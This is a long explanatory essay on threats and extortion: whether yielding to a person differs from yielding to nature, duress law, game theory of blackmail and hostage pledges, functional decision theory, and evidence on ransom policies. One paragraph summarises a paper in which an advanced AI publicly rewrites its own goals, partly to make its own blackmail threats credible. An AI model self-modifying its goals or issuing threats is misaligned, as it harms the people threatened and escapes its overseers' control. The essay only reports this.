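There is a decent case that a threat from a person is worse. Anderson thinks that being in another person's power is often more degrading and disruptive than facing the demands of nature, even when nature's demands are heavier. Garnett, who gave the example of the two pharmacists, argues that the harm of coercion is having someone else's will determine what you do, rather than losing an option. A robber's threat removes the victim's option of keeping both her money and her safety whether or not she gives in, but on Garnett's view she is coerced only if she gives in. He also imagines a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have collapsed from a heart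 attack if his victim had refused to pay. The victim could have kept his money unharmed, so the threat took no option from him, but it still coerced him.

Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, applies a similar idea to a puzzle about free will. Some philosophers think people can act freely even if natural causes settled long ago what they would do. Their critics imagine Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a fertilised egg so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. If Ernie isn't free, the critics argue, it is hard to see how someone could be free when natural causes have settled what they do. Garnett answers that Ernie lacks a valuable kind of independence from other people's wills, though Garnett doesn't think moral responsibility requires it. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation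 cases*, raise several challenges to views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects freedom and responsibility.

Suppose Garnett is right and the council values the harm of giving in at $60,000. The extraction price of the letter falls from $100,000 to $40,000, so the council refuses the original demand. The writer can then ask for $39,000, or enclose the photograph from the control room, which raises the price to nearly $2 million. Garnett accepts that a well-designed threat leaves the victim better off yielding, even after counting the value of defiance. A finite cost makes threats less profitable but doesn't stop them, and it makes little difference to an agent that already multiplies the flood's weight by ten. An infinite cost would stop them, but the council would then have to let a country drown rather than pay a dollar.

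Adding things to outcomes could also make the consistency principle empty. If "paid a threatener" can be part of an outcome, so can "paid a man with a beard", and a council that hires only clean-shaven contractors is no longer treating identical options differently. Even someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, could satisfy the principle by claiming that getting A instead of B is a different outcome from getting A instead of C. Nobody could then violate the principle, so satisfying it would not help justify a choice.

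Garnett discusses a related dispute about the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of options. Pettit identifies an option partly by the features that make people want it or not, so a threat replaces the original option with a new, worse one. Others say that the original option survives and the threat removes only a combination, such as keeping both one's money and one's safety. Decision theory can't settle this alone, because the answer depends on which features are worth caring about.

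A sensible restriction is to admit a feature only if the agent can give a reason for caring about it, and cares about it wherever it occurs. It is much easier to give a reason for caring about coercion than about beards. The second condition can be tested by looking at the agent's choices. If the council considers giving in as bad as losing $60,000, it should be willing to spend up to $100,000 on a lock rather than pay a threatener $40,000, when both would stop the flood equally well. If it would always choose the cheaper remedy when nobody was discussing principles, it doesn't really care about coercion that much.

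The council might also dislike seeing a wrongdoer profit. If it worries that he will buy explosives or inspire imitators, the policy comparison already includes those risks, so counting them again would be a mistake. Any further harm from his undeserved gain would have to be enormous to matter beside a flood.

This reply looks much weaker when the village is at risk. By refusing to give in, the councillors would spare themselves an indignity but expose the villagers to the flood. Many people will admire someone who risks her own life to defy a bully, but it is hard to admire councillors who risk other people's lives to avoid feeling bullied.

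### Reasons that don't concern outcomes

Perhaps the difference is that the letter-writer wrongs someone and the river doesn't. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) starts from cases where a threat seems wrong because the threatened act would be wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but not to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. Pressure on the employee's will can't explain this, because the wrongful threat is easier to resist.

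Losing options can't explain why a person's involvement matters either. Someone who threatens to pour beer on a man's head if he sits at the bar takes away his option of sitting there with a dry head. Taking the last stool removes the same option but doesn't wrong him.

White argues that a threatener wrongly shifts a responsibility onto the target. A mugger is responsible for making sure that she doesn't shoot people. When she threatens to shoot unless she gets a wallet, she abandons that responsibility and leaves it to the victim, who has to hand over his wallet to ensure that she does what she ought to do anyway. White compares this to a transfer of property by theft, which has real effects but no moral validity. A passer-by who warns you that Ralph punches people who mention his nose also gives you something new to worry about, but the passer-by doesn't wrong you, because he hasn't abandoned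 any responsibility of his own.

White can also explain the case of the clerk who demanded $50,000 for not reporting the councillor's theft, which was hard for rights-based definitions to explain. In White's example, a man may be entitled to tell a woman's spouse about her affair, but because telling would cause a lot of pain, he has a duty to judge whether it is justified. If he offers to keep quiet for money, he makes the decision depend on whether she pays. If he threatens to tell unless she confesses, he may still be using his own judgment, which White finds less objectionable. Similarly, the clerk makes reporting a crime to the police depend on a payment.

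A river has no responsibilities to abandon, so White has found a real difference between the flood and the letter that doesn't depend on outcomes or odds. It is less clear how that difference should affect what the council does. The letter-writer's wrongdoing is a reason to blame him and, if possible, arrest him. It doesn't follow that his target should refuse his demand, any more than a robbery victim should refuse to hand over money because robbery is wrong.

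White's account can even count against refusing. He imagines that the mugger threatens to shoot an innocent third party instead of the wallet's owner, who now has to consider that person's life when he decides what to do with his money. If the owner refuses and the mugger shoots, the mugger is mainly to blame, but others may reasonably criticise the owner for callous disregard. White adds that even someone who is right to refuse may have to answer for letting the threat go ahead. The village is in the third party's position, so on this account the council can't tell the villagers that the flood was solely the saboteur's responsibility.

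Gideon Yaffe argued in 2003 that coercers, unlike circumstances, track how their victims respond. If a town finds a way around a saboteur's threat, he can look for another threat, but a storm doesn't change course because a town has prepared for it. Anderson similarly complains that most theories of coercion since Nozick describe how the victim's situation has changed and treat the coercer as a sort of natural disaster that sets the terms and then disappears. Real coercers choose their targets, look for weak points, and change their demands and threats to suit themselves. Giving in may leave a coercer's power intact or even add to it, because he gains money and a reputation for success.

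These are good reasons to find out who is behind a danger, but most of them are predictions about outcomes. If the writer is likely to come back, the expected cost of paying him is more than $50,000, and the council should correct its figures. The only remaining moral objection is then to being at the disposal of someone who adapts to whatever you do, which is close to the harm Garnett describes. If the writer will take the money, emigrate and never write again, tracking gives the council little reason to refuse.

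Tracking matters to the village if it makes payment futile. A saboteur who asks for more each time may eventually demand more than the village can raise, and then the payments will only have delayed the flood. If he would stop after one payment, the villagers have no reason to risk the flood just because he could have changed his mind.

Moral reasons to refuse are much stronger when the act demanded is itself wrong. White discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Pedro will kill twenty villagers unless Jim kills one of them. Jim has a strong reason not to shoot, because he would be a killer, and that reason doesn't depend on deterring anyone. As White describes the case, Pedro doesn't care what Jim decides, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't discourage him. The letter-writer cares a lot about the council's decision, so refusing might deter people like him. But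 he only wants money, and paying him to save a village isn't wrong unless it helps him threaten another.

### Duress and necessity in criminal law

Criminal courts face a version of this question, usually when someone under pressure has harmed or endangered another person. One driver carries a bomb across a city because gunmen are holding his family. Another drives through a stranger's garden to get his family away from a flood. A court has to decide whether it matters that people caused only the first emergency.

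English law has one defence for people who commit crimes because of threats, called *duress by threats*, and another for people who do so because of dangerous circumstances, called *duress of circumstances*. The courts apply similar tests to both. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that has influenced many American states, separates the two situations more sharply. Section 2.09 can excuse someone who commits a crime because another person used or threatened unlawful force. Section 3.02 can justify a crime that prevents a greater evil, whether that evil comes from a person or from nature. The source therefore matters most for people who give in to pressure without preventing a greater evil, because section 2.09 can excuse them only if the pressure came from a person.

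The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for treating threats differently from natural emergencies. If courts readily excuse people who give in to threats, giving in becomes more reasonable and threats work better. Strict courts may make targets less likely to give in, which makes threatening them less useful. Court rulings don't affect how often floods happen, so courts can judge people who flee a flood without worrying about encouraging more of them.

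The policy argument also applies to courts, and it suggests that the law should be stricter about threats than about floods. But Section 2.09 gives people who yield to threats an excuse that isn't available to people who panic in a flood. Leniency may be justified, because a driver who thinks his family will die within the hour probably isn't thinking about prison. In that case, a strict rule would punish him without discouraging any gunmen.

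Two other tests for responsibility don't depend on the source of the pressure. A lesser-evil test excuses someone who injures a stranger to avoid being killed, but not someone who kills a stranger to avoid an injury. One objection in the encyclopedia is that nobody may seize one person's spare kidney to save another's life, although that would also be the lesser evil. A psychological test, roughly that of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, bases the excuse on how much pressure the person was under. But people do terrible things for fame, wealth or love, and few would excuse them because the temptation was strong. Both tests need a further principle about which pressures count, and under the psychological test human threats might be among them.

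The driver endangers a stranger by yielding to a threat, whereas the council would endanger strangers by refusing to yield. A court that denies the driver a defence in order to discourage gunmen punishes someone who knowingly put others in danger. But if the council refuses the letter's demand in order to discourage saboteurs, villagers who have done nothing may suffer. The council therefore seems to have good reason to seek the village's agreement in advance, or to make an exception when outsiders are at risk. However, a saboteur who learns of the exception will threaten the village instead of the town.

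## When does a policy of refusing threats prevent them?

The calculation that favored refusing the letter was based on the assumption that a town known for refusing would get an average of one letter every two years instead of 20 a year. Such a drop can happen only if people who might send letters expect a refusal, believe the council will stick to it when the danger looks real, and want something that a refusal denies them. A game with two players and one small demand shows why these conditions are hard to meet.

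### Alice's button

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She can threaten to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she does, Bob decides whether to yield, and if he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button.

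| What happens | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $0 | $0 |

Game theorists usually solve a game like this from the last move backwards. If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing, so she won't press it if she cares only about money. Bob can work this out and refuse, so Alice has no reason to threaten him.

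The threat can work only if Bob thinks she might press the button anyway. She might be angry, or want other people to fear her, or have wired the button to trigger automatically unless the money arrives. If she has wired it, Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he doesn't, so he should pay.

Now suppose Bob always refuses, and Alice knows this before she wires the button. Wiring it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she leaves him alone. Bob therefore wants Alice to expect a refusal, but if a credible threat arrives, he wants to pay. Alice knows this too, so she won't believe him if he just says he'll refuse.

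Bob can make his refusal more believable by making it worse for himself to yield. He might announce publicly that he never pays, so that paying would embarrass him, or promise to give a friend money if he ever does. He would have to promise the friend more than $9,000 to make refusing the better choice once Alice has wired the button. If she wired it without hearing about the promise, Bob loses everything instead of $1,000.

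### Governments that promise never to negotiate

Hostage-taking puts governments in Bob's position. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit itself in advance to not negotiating. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government moves first and decides how much to spend on deterrence, such as guards. The more it spends, the more likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack with or without concessions.

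The terrorists' decision can be written as an inequality. Let *F* be the chance that the attempt fails and *q* the chance that the government concedes if it succeeds. Let *m* be what concessions are worth to the terrorists, *n* what they get from holding hostages without winning concessions, and *c* the cost of a failed attempt. They attack if

(1 − *F*) × [*q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *n*] > *F* × *c*.

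If the terrorists believe a pledge never to concede, *q* is 0. If they also gain nothing from holding hostages in itself, *n* is 0 and the left-hand side is also 0, so they have no reason to attack, however bad the guards are. This is the usual argument for never negotiating.

It is much weaker if *n* is positive, for instance because a siege gets a group's cause into the newspapers. Suppose *m* is 100, *n* is 10 and *c* is 40. Even if everybody believes the pledge, the guards have to stop more than 20% of attempts to deter attacks. That threshold rises to about 32% if the terrorists think there is a 10% chance that the government will give in, and to about 48% if they think there is a 30% chance.

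According to Sandler and Arce, Lapan and Sandler showed that the policy's success depends on four conditions:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- Neither side is missing important information. In particular, the government knows beforehand what refusing could cost it.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- The government spends enough on deterrence to make attempts fail.

The second condition can fail because a government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. If terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing may be worse for the government than conceding, and it will regret the pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out.

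Governments that pledged not to give in to hostage-takers have broken the pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists took hostage at Maalot in May 1974. Sandler and Arce (2007), in *Terrorism*, identify at least five unstated assumptions behind the policy and think they seldom hold in practice.

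A binding pledge would take the choice away from whoever is in office during the crisis. Sandler and Arce's examples are a constitutional amendment and a heavy punishment for leaders who concede. The 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion article *Children Held Hostage* suggests that the United States consider having no declared policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had never announced what he would do about hostages, so he could make a concession to a gang without losing credibility, while the American government lost much of its own when its secret arms sales to Iran came out. Having no declared policy protects a government from embarrassment but gives up whatever deterrence a believable pledge would provide.

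### When the hostage is a town

An agent that gives rare disasters heavy weight will consider more hostages valuable enough to justify breaking its pledge to refuse threats. The council's figures show how quickly this happens.

For a council that maximizes expected value, a reputation for refusing threats is worth $950,000 a year on the earlier figures. Suppose a single payment would destroy that reputation for ten years. Paying would then cost the council $9.5 million in lost protection plus the $50,000 demand, so it should refuse unless the chance of the $1 billion flood is more than about 1 in 105.

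For a council that weights floods at ten times their probability, a reputation for refusing threats is worth only $500,000 a year, or $5 million over the ten years. The council also counts the danger in each letter as ten times larger. Together, these effects mean it will break its pledge when the chance of a flood is more than about 1 in 2,000, a threshold nearly 20 times lower than it would be without the heavy weighting.

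The photograph of the sluice-gate control room raised the odds to about 1 in 500, which is between the two breaking points. The first council counts the danger as a loss of $2 million and refuses, while the second counts it as $20 million and pays.

Letter-writers can look for good photographs, just as terrorists look for valuable hostages. A council with a low breaking point will therefore receive more letters that exceed it than its past experience suggests. It could try to commit itself to refusing, as Bob did with the forfeit, but it would then be committed to running a risk that it considers unacceptable.

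### Refusing without a pledge

Some decision theorists think an agent shouldn't need a pledge. Bob has trouble because he decides one way beforehand and another way once the threat is real. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results from now on. Bob can't cause Alice not to have threatened him, so he pays when he faces a wired button.

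Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, and Nate Soares proposed an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, like a calculator's answer. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men worked, the agent should answer the question "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

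"Functional Decision Theory" describes a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and an agent called Fiona $1 million if it got out. The blackmailer has a program that will publish the information unless Fiona wires her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. To avoid hurting herself, she runs it only if she predicts that Fiona will pay, and her predictions are perfect. Suppose Fiona receives the blackmail letter.

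Someone who follows causal decision theory compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pays. Fiona instead considers what her decision procedure does with a letter like this one. If it pays, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and sent the letter, and Fiona loses $1,000. If it refuses, the blackmailer will have foreseen that too and sent no letter, so Fiona loses nothing. Fiona therefore refuses. The blackmailer predicts this and never runs the program.

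Fiona reaches the same decision before and after the letter arrives, so she won't be tempted later as Bob will, and she doesn't need a promise or a forfeit to hold her to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even with the letter in her hand, she wouldn't want to switch temporarily to causal decision theory, because an agent that did so would attract more letters.

The obvious objection is that Fiona has already received the letter, so she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. In his critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the disagreement to what counts as success. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a pattern of behavior is rational if it benefits the agent who has it, and agents who refuse blackmail do better overall. Someone who thinks that rationality concerns only the choice still open to Fiona can agree that agents who refuse do better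 and still say that she is making a mistake by refusing.

Even by the standard of success, refusing is best only if the blackmailer predicts very well. Suppose she misjudges a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse and the same fraction of those who would pay. Someone who would refuse has a probability *e* of getting a letter by mistake and losing $1 million. Someone who would pay has a probability 1 − *e* of getting a letter and losing $1,000. Refusing has the smaller expected loss only if *e* is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that weights an unlikely loss at ten times its probability would refuse only if *e* were below about 1 in 10,000.

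Under this theory, Fiona doesn't refuse every blackmailer, either. If a blackmailer sends the letter to everybody without predicting how they will respond, Fiona's way of deciding has no effect on whether she receives one. She then compares paying $1,000 with losing $1 million, just as the causal decision theorist does, and pays.

### What if the threatener commits first?

A blackmailer who knew all this might deliberately stop predicting. Suppose Alice chooses between two policies. She can check what Bob would do and threaten him only if he would pay, or threaten him without checking and press the button whenever he refuses. Bob can pay whenever someone threatens him or never pay.

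| | Bob pays when threatened | Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice checks first | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | No threat, $0 for both |
| Alice never checks | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

Two of the four combinations are stable, meaning neither player would gain by switching policy alone. In one, Alice checks and Bob never pays, so there is no threat. In the other, Alice never checks and Bob pays. Each player would like to commit before the other chooses, Bob to never paying and Alice to never checking.

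Better foresight doesn't obviously help either the threatener or the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's programs and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might give up because it foresees that the target will refuse, but the paper finds it just as plausible that the target will give in because it foresees that the threatener will verifiably commit to carrying out the threat. If only one of them can predict the other, the advantage may go to the one that can't, because the one that can will see that the other's commitment is real and have to adapt to it.

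Blackmailers and their targets can use the same tools. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses an advanced AI that can publicly change its own goals. The AI could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers who believed the change would probably leave it alone. It could also change its goals to make its own blackmail threats credible. The paper adds that the defensive change would be hard to design, because blackmail is difficult to define and the AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies to join its side.

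Someone who favors functional decision theory might answer that Alice stopped checking only because she expected people like Bob to pay. On this view, her policy is an attempt to influence him, and he should refuse her as firmly as he would refuse an ordinary threat. This reasonably extends response-dependence from the threat to the reason for becoming someone who makes it. But Alice can likewise argue that Bob adopted his policy of never paying only because he expected people like her to check first, so she should ignore it. If both act on this reasoning, they end up in the bottom right cell of the table, where Bob loses everything and Alice loses $500.

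### What might favor the target

The table isn't quite symmetrical. If Bob's policy is already fixed, Alice never gains by refusing to check. She gets the same $1,000 if he pays, and she loses $500 if he doesn't. Her policy helps her only if Bob learns about it and gives in. The council has an advantage because it can pass a public resolution against paying, while a letter-writer who hides his name to stay out of prison will find it hard to prove that he has committed to his policy.

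Alice also runs a risk if she can't tell which kind of Bob she is dealing with. If she commits to her threat without knowing, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so she needs him to pay more than a third of the time. Bob can raise that threshold with a counterthreat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he has a button of his own that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to use it when she uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and she needs him to pay more than five times in seven. But he would lose $11,000 if she pressed her button anyway. A counterthreat also has to be believable, and it can look to others like preparation for making threats.

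A more ambitious hope is that targets will cooperate. Extortion usually destroys more value than it creates, so people who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets have a common interest in making it unprofitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that threats would be pointless in a population where nobody gives in and everyone is quick to punish. It also suggests that an agent might refuse to extort anyone if its choice is linked to those of similar agents, because becoming a threatener would then make it more likely to become a target. This requires the links to be strong, and there is little reason to think a man threatening a town council by letter reasons this way.

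Cooperation among targets is difficult because each would like the others to do the work. Sandler and Arce illustrate this with the United States and the European Union facing the same terrorists. Suppose that each attack on the group costs the one that makes it 6 and gives each of them 4. If both act, each comes out ahead by 2. But if one acts alone, it loses 2 while the other gains 4, so each prefers to leave it to the other, and neither acts. If the United States is the terrorists' favorite target and gets 8 from its own action, it will act alone, and the European Union will get its 4 without acting. A gang that divides its threats evenly among many towns may therefore be safer than a gang that concentrates on a single rich town.

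Some targets may also make their own deals with the people threatening them. Sandler and Arce describe countries that let terrorists operate from their territory as long as the attacks don't hurt the host, which undoes other countries' efforts to suppress the group. The equivalent for the council would be a neighboring town that lets the gang store its explosives there in return for being left alone.

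Refusal can also move threats without reducing their number. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people. Countries that protect themselves separately can spend too much, because some of their spending only moves attacks elsewhere. If the council's letters fall from 20 to 0.5 when it starts to refuse, some of the missing letters may have gone to the next town along the river. The council is better off, but the valley as a whole may not be. If all the towns refuse, the writers have no easier target, and some may return to the council.

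### Threateners who don't respond to policy

Some threateners would go ahead even if they expected a refusal, contrary to what we have assumed so far. In Lapan and Sandler's game, a fanatical group may value a failed attack because it advertises the cause or produces martyrs. In the inequality, *c* is then negative, since failure is a benefit. If the group also gains from holding hostages, it attacks regardless of what the government has pledged or how many guards there are.

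A vengeful threatener may want to hurt the town for something it did years ago and also ask for money. If he will open the sluice gate whether or not the council pays, the council should keep its money, however heavily it weights floods. Sandler and Arce's 2007 chapter covers both terrorists who want revenge and those who want a resolution, a difference that matters a lot to a government deciding whether a concession will end the threat.

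Others are misinformed. Some writers have never heard of the council's policy, and others may have read about a government that broke its pledge and concluded that all governments do. The council can reach some of these people through publicity, which has no effect on a river, but publicity doesn't help once the writer has acted.

For the council, threats from all these people are like natural hazards, because its reputation doesn't change how many arrive. *R*, the number of letters that a refusing town still gets, can't fall below the number these people send. The more heavily the council weights floods, the fewer of these letters it takes to make refusing the worse policy.

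The earlier comparison of the two policies underestimates the cost of refusing if the people who can't be deterred are also the most dangerous. The 1 in 10,000 chance was an average across all the letters. Suppose that 19.5 of the 20 letters a year come from cranks who would never do anything, and that all the danger comes from one fanatic who writes every other year. To produce the same average, each of his letters must have a 1 in 250 chance of ending in a flood. A policy of refusal stops the cranks' letters but not his. Refusing then has an expected cost of $2 million a year, which is 40 times the earlier estimate and twice the cost of paying everyone, if payment would satisfy him. Sandler and Arce describe similar sorting when governments make concessions. In their model, an offer that satisfies a group's moderates leaves the hardliners, who turn to violence.

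A threatening letter should worry a council more if the town is known for refusing to pay than if the town pays, because the writer has either not heard of the policy or not been deterred by it. If the council could reliably identify a fanatic whom the policy doesn't deter, it could consider paying him as it would consider buying a barrier, by comparing the price with the reduction in danger. But if people learned that the council pays fanatics, ordinary extortionists would start writing like them. A better lock on the sluice gate protects the town from both without giving anyone a reason to send more threats.

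## What happened where ransoms were refused or banned?

The council's guess about how much refusing would reduce the number of letters it receives was only an illustration. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs have made many thousands of real demands, so researchers can try to measure the effect of refusing.

Arguments about no-ransom policies tend to conflate three claims: that refusing leads to fewer threats, that it makes things worse for people already in danger, and that governments that promise to refuse will do so. The evidence is much stronger for the second claim than for the first.

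### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

The United States came to its no-concessions policy without much planning. Jenkins (2018) traces the history in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the RAND Corporation. At first the State Department mainly wanted host countries to take responsibility for protecting diplomats. When guerrillas seized the American ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. In March 1973, the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. In answer to a question at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail, and his answer became general policy. The terrorists heard the news and, within hours, murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

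Deterrence later became the main justification for refusing ransoms. In 2012 David Cohen, an American official who tracked terrorist finance, said that hostage-takers preferred not to seize Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, examined how the rate of kidnappings in three groups of countries responded when kidnappers won concessions. Their model treats the number of kidnappings in a period as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate changed. They estimated that concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings for 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more for 1978–2013.

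Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The post-2001 estimates compare countries where about a tenth of hostage cases ended in concessions with countries where closer to a quarter did. None of these countries always paid or never paid, so the difference between always paying and never paying could be larger than the estimates suggest. The last two rows aren't independent confirmations, because they overlap heavily. Eight of the ten countries thought to pay belong to the European Union.

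A bigger worry is that control of territory might explain both the concessions and the kidnappings. A group with enough desert to hide hostages for months can more easily hold out for a ransom and seize more people. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers took a number of victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans. The kidnapping rate for Europeans could therefore have risen because al-Qaeda expanded there.

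### Do kidnappers choose by nationality?

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The Washington think tank compiled public records of 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. If refusing protected people, the United States and Britain should not rank first and fourth, because they have the strictest policies.

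These are raw counts, however. The United States has about five times the population of France but lost only about one and a half times as many people to kidnappers. A fair comparison requires knowing how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach, and a list of hostages doesn't provide that number. Without it, the counts neither support nor refute the policy.

Another study, written for West Point by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton in 2015 and reviewed by Jenkins, found no noticeable rise in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying ransoms. Loertscher and Milton thought jihadists mostly seized whoever happened to be within reach. In some countries, criminal gangs take anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists, who then find out who the hostages are and decide how to use them.

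The studies might not conflict as much as they seem to. Suppose a group in the Sahara gets a large ransom for a French engineer and uses it to hire more kidnappers, who then stop every foreign car they see. The payment has caused more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues argue, but the new victims come from every country, as Loertscher and Milton found. A country that refuses to pay in this situation protects everyone's citizens slightly and equally, while its own hostages suffer for the policy. This can't fully explain the findings, because the economists found different changes for different groups of countries.

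The matter is hard to settle with so few cases. The database that Jenkins uses lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, then 48 and 46 in the next two periods. There is no clear pattern after the policy was announced in 1973, and one wave of kidnappings in Lebanon or Colombia can dominate a decade's count.

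Many of these kidnappers had little reason to think about Washington's policy. The database attributes 118 of the 356 cases to unknown perpetrators, most of whom appear to have been criminals after cash, which they could get from an employer as well as from a government. The American policy never stopped families and companies from paying. Other kidnappers wanted things they could get even if a ransom was refused, such as publicity or a shield against bombing. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that terrorists usually begin with political demands and ask for money later as a "Plan B". It also notes that the captors of 17 hostages in Syria made no ransom demand for many months.

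The histories of individual countries give better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers. After Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, guerrillas seized the German ambassador and won the release of 40, then seized the Swiss ambassador and won the release of 70. In Argentina the government refused concessions, so the guerrillas turned to corporations, whose payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, something similar happened in the 1790s, when pirates from Tripoli demanded payment after Congress sent $1 million to free sailors held by Algerian pirates.

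Refusing did not end kidnapping in Uruguay, where the guerrillas often wanted only publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, three countries with different policies on concessions. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He adds that American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet the crime is uncommon in the United States because the police usually catch the kidnappers. He tentatively concludes that there is stronger evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it.

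Ransoms can make a group more dangerous in other ways. Argentina's guerrillas could raise more than $1 million from one kidnapping, a sum that took Uruguay's guerrillas about 30 bank robberies. But the effect depends on the group's other income. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* puts ransoms at no more than 4% of the income of the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014.

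### What refusing costs the hostages

The differences between countries are much larger once kidnappers have their victims. These figures come from New America's database, and the third row is what remains after subtracting the first two from its totals:

| Nationality | Taken since 2001 | Murdered | Murdered, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
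| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American hostages. Loertscher and Milton similarly found that jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

Jihadists also hate the United States more than they hate Austria, so they might kill more Americans whatever the US ransom policy was. Comparing hostages who had the same captors at about the same time partly addresses this. In Syria, ISIS held 16 continental Europeans and released 14. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. But even among these hostages, killing an American may have been worth more to ISIS as propaganda than killing a Dane.

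Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 32% of the British hostages they held, while other kidnappers killed 6%. The British government refuses to pay either kind of captor, but Jenkins notes that some of the other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private sources. The lower death rate may mean that payment saves lives, or that people who kidnap for money are less likely to kill.

France changed its policy, so outcomes for its hostages can be compared before and after without comparing nationalities. After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau in 2010, President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 came after that attempt. This figure doesn't account for how many French hostages there were in each period, and it doesn't separate the effect of refusing ransoms from the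 effect of using force. Four of the 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for actual or threatened rescues. Across the whole database, a fifth of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists resulted in the hostage's death.

These comparisons are all imperfect, but they all show large differences in the same direction. A government that refuses to pay should expect to lose more of the current hostages. Whether refusing saves anyone else depends on its effect on future kidnappings, which is much less certain.

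### Do governments keep the promise?

According to the first table, someone made concessions in 23.1% of American hostage cases between 1978 and 2000, a higher rate than for any other group, although the United States had promised to make none. This is partly because the United States secretly sold arms to Iran under Reagan, who had proclaimed in 1985 that "America will never make concessions to terrorists", as War on the Rocks recalls, and partly because other governments made concessions. When hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon in 1985 and demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners in Israel, the United States promised only not to retaliate against Lebanon. Israel released some prisoners during the talks, saying this was unrelated to the hijacking, and released 700 more after the last hostages were free.

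A kidnapper who watched this would learn that seizing Americans gets prisoners released, and he would hardly care which government signed the papers.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US government will not pay ransom*, European governments all deny paying ransoms, but there is plenty of evidence that they yield to public pressure and pay, sometimes many millions of dollars. France paid ISIS in 2014, four years after resolving to be tougher.

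This secrecy affects the research too. If a government hides a payment well enough, researchers will record a refusal, and the hostage's release will look like good luck. Some kidnappers have made the opposite mistake and taken successful rescues to be cover stories for ransoms, so a government can refuse to pay and still get a reputation for paying.

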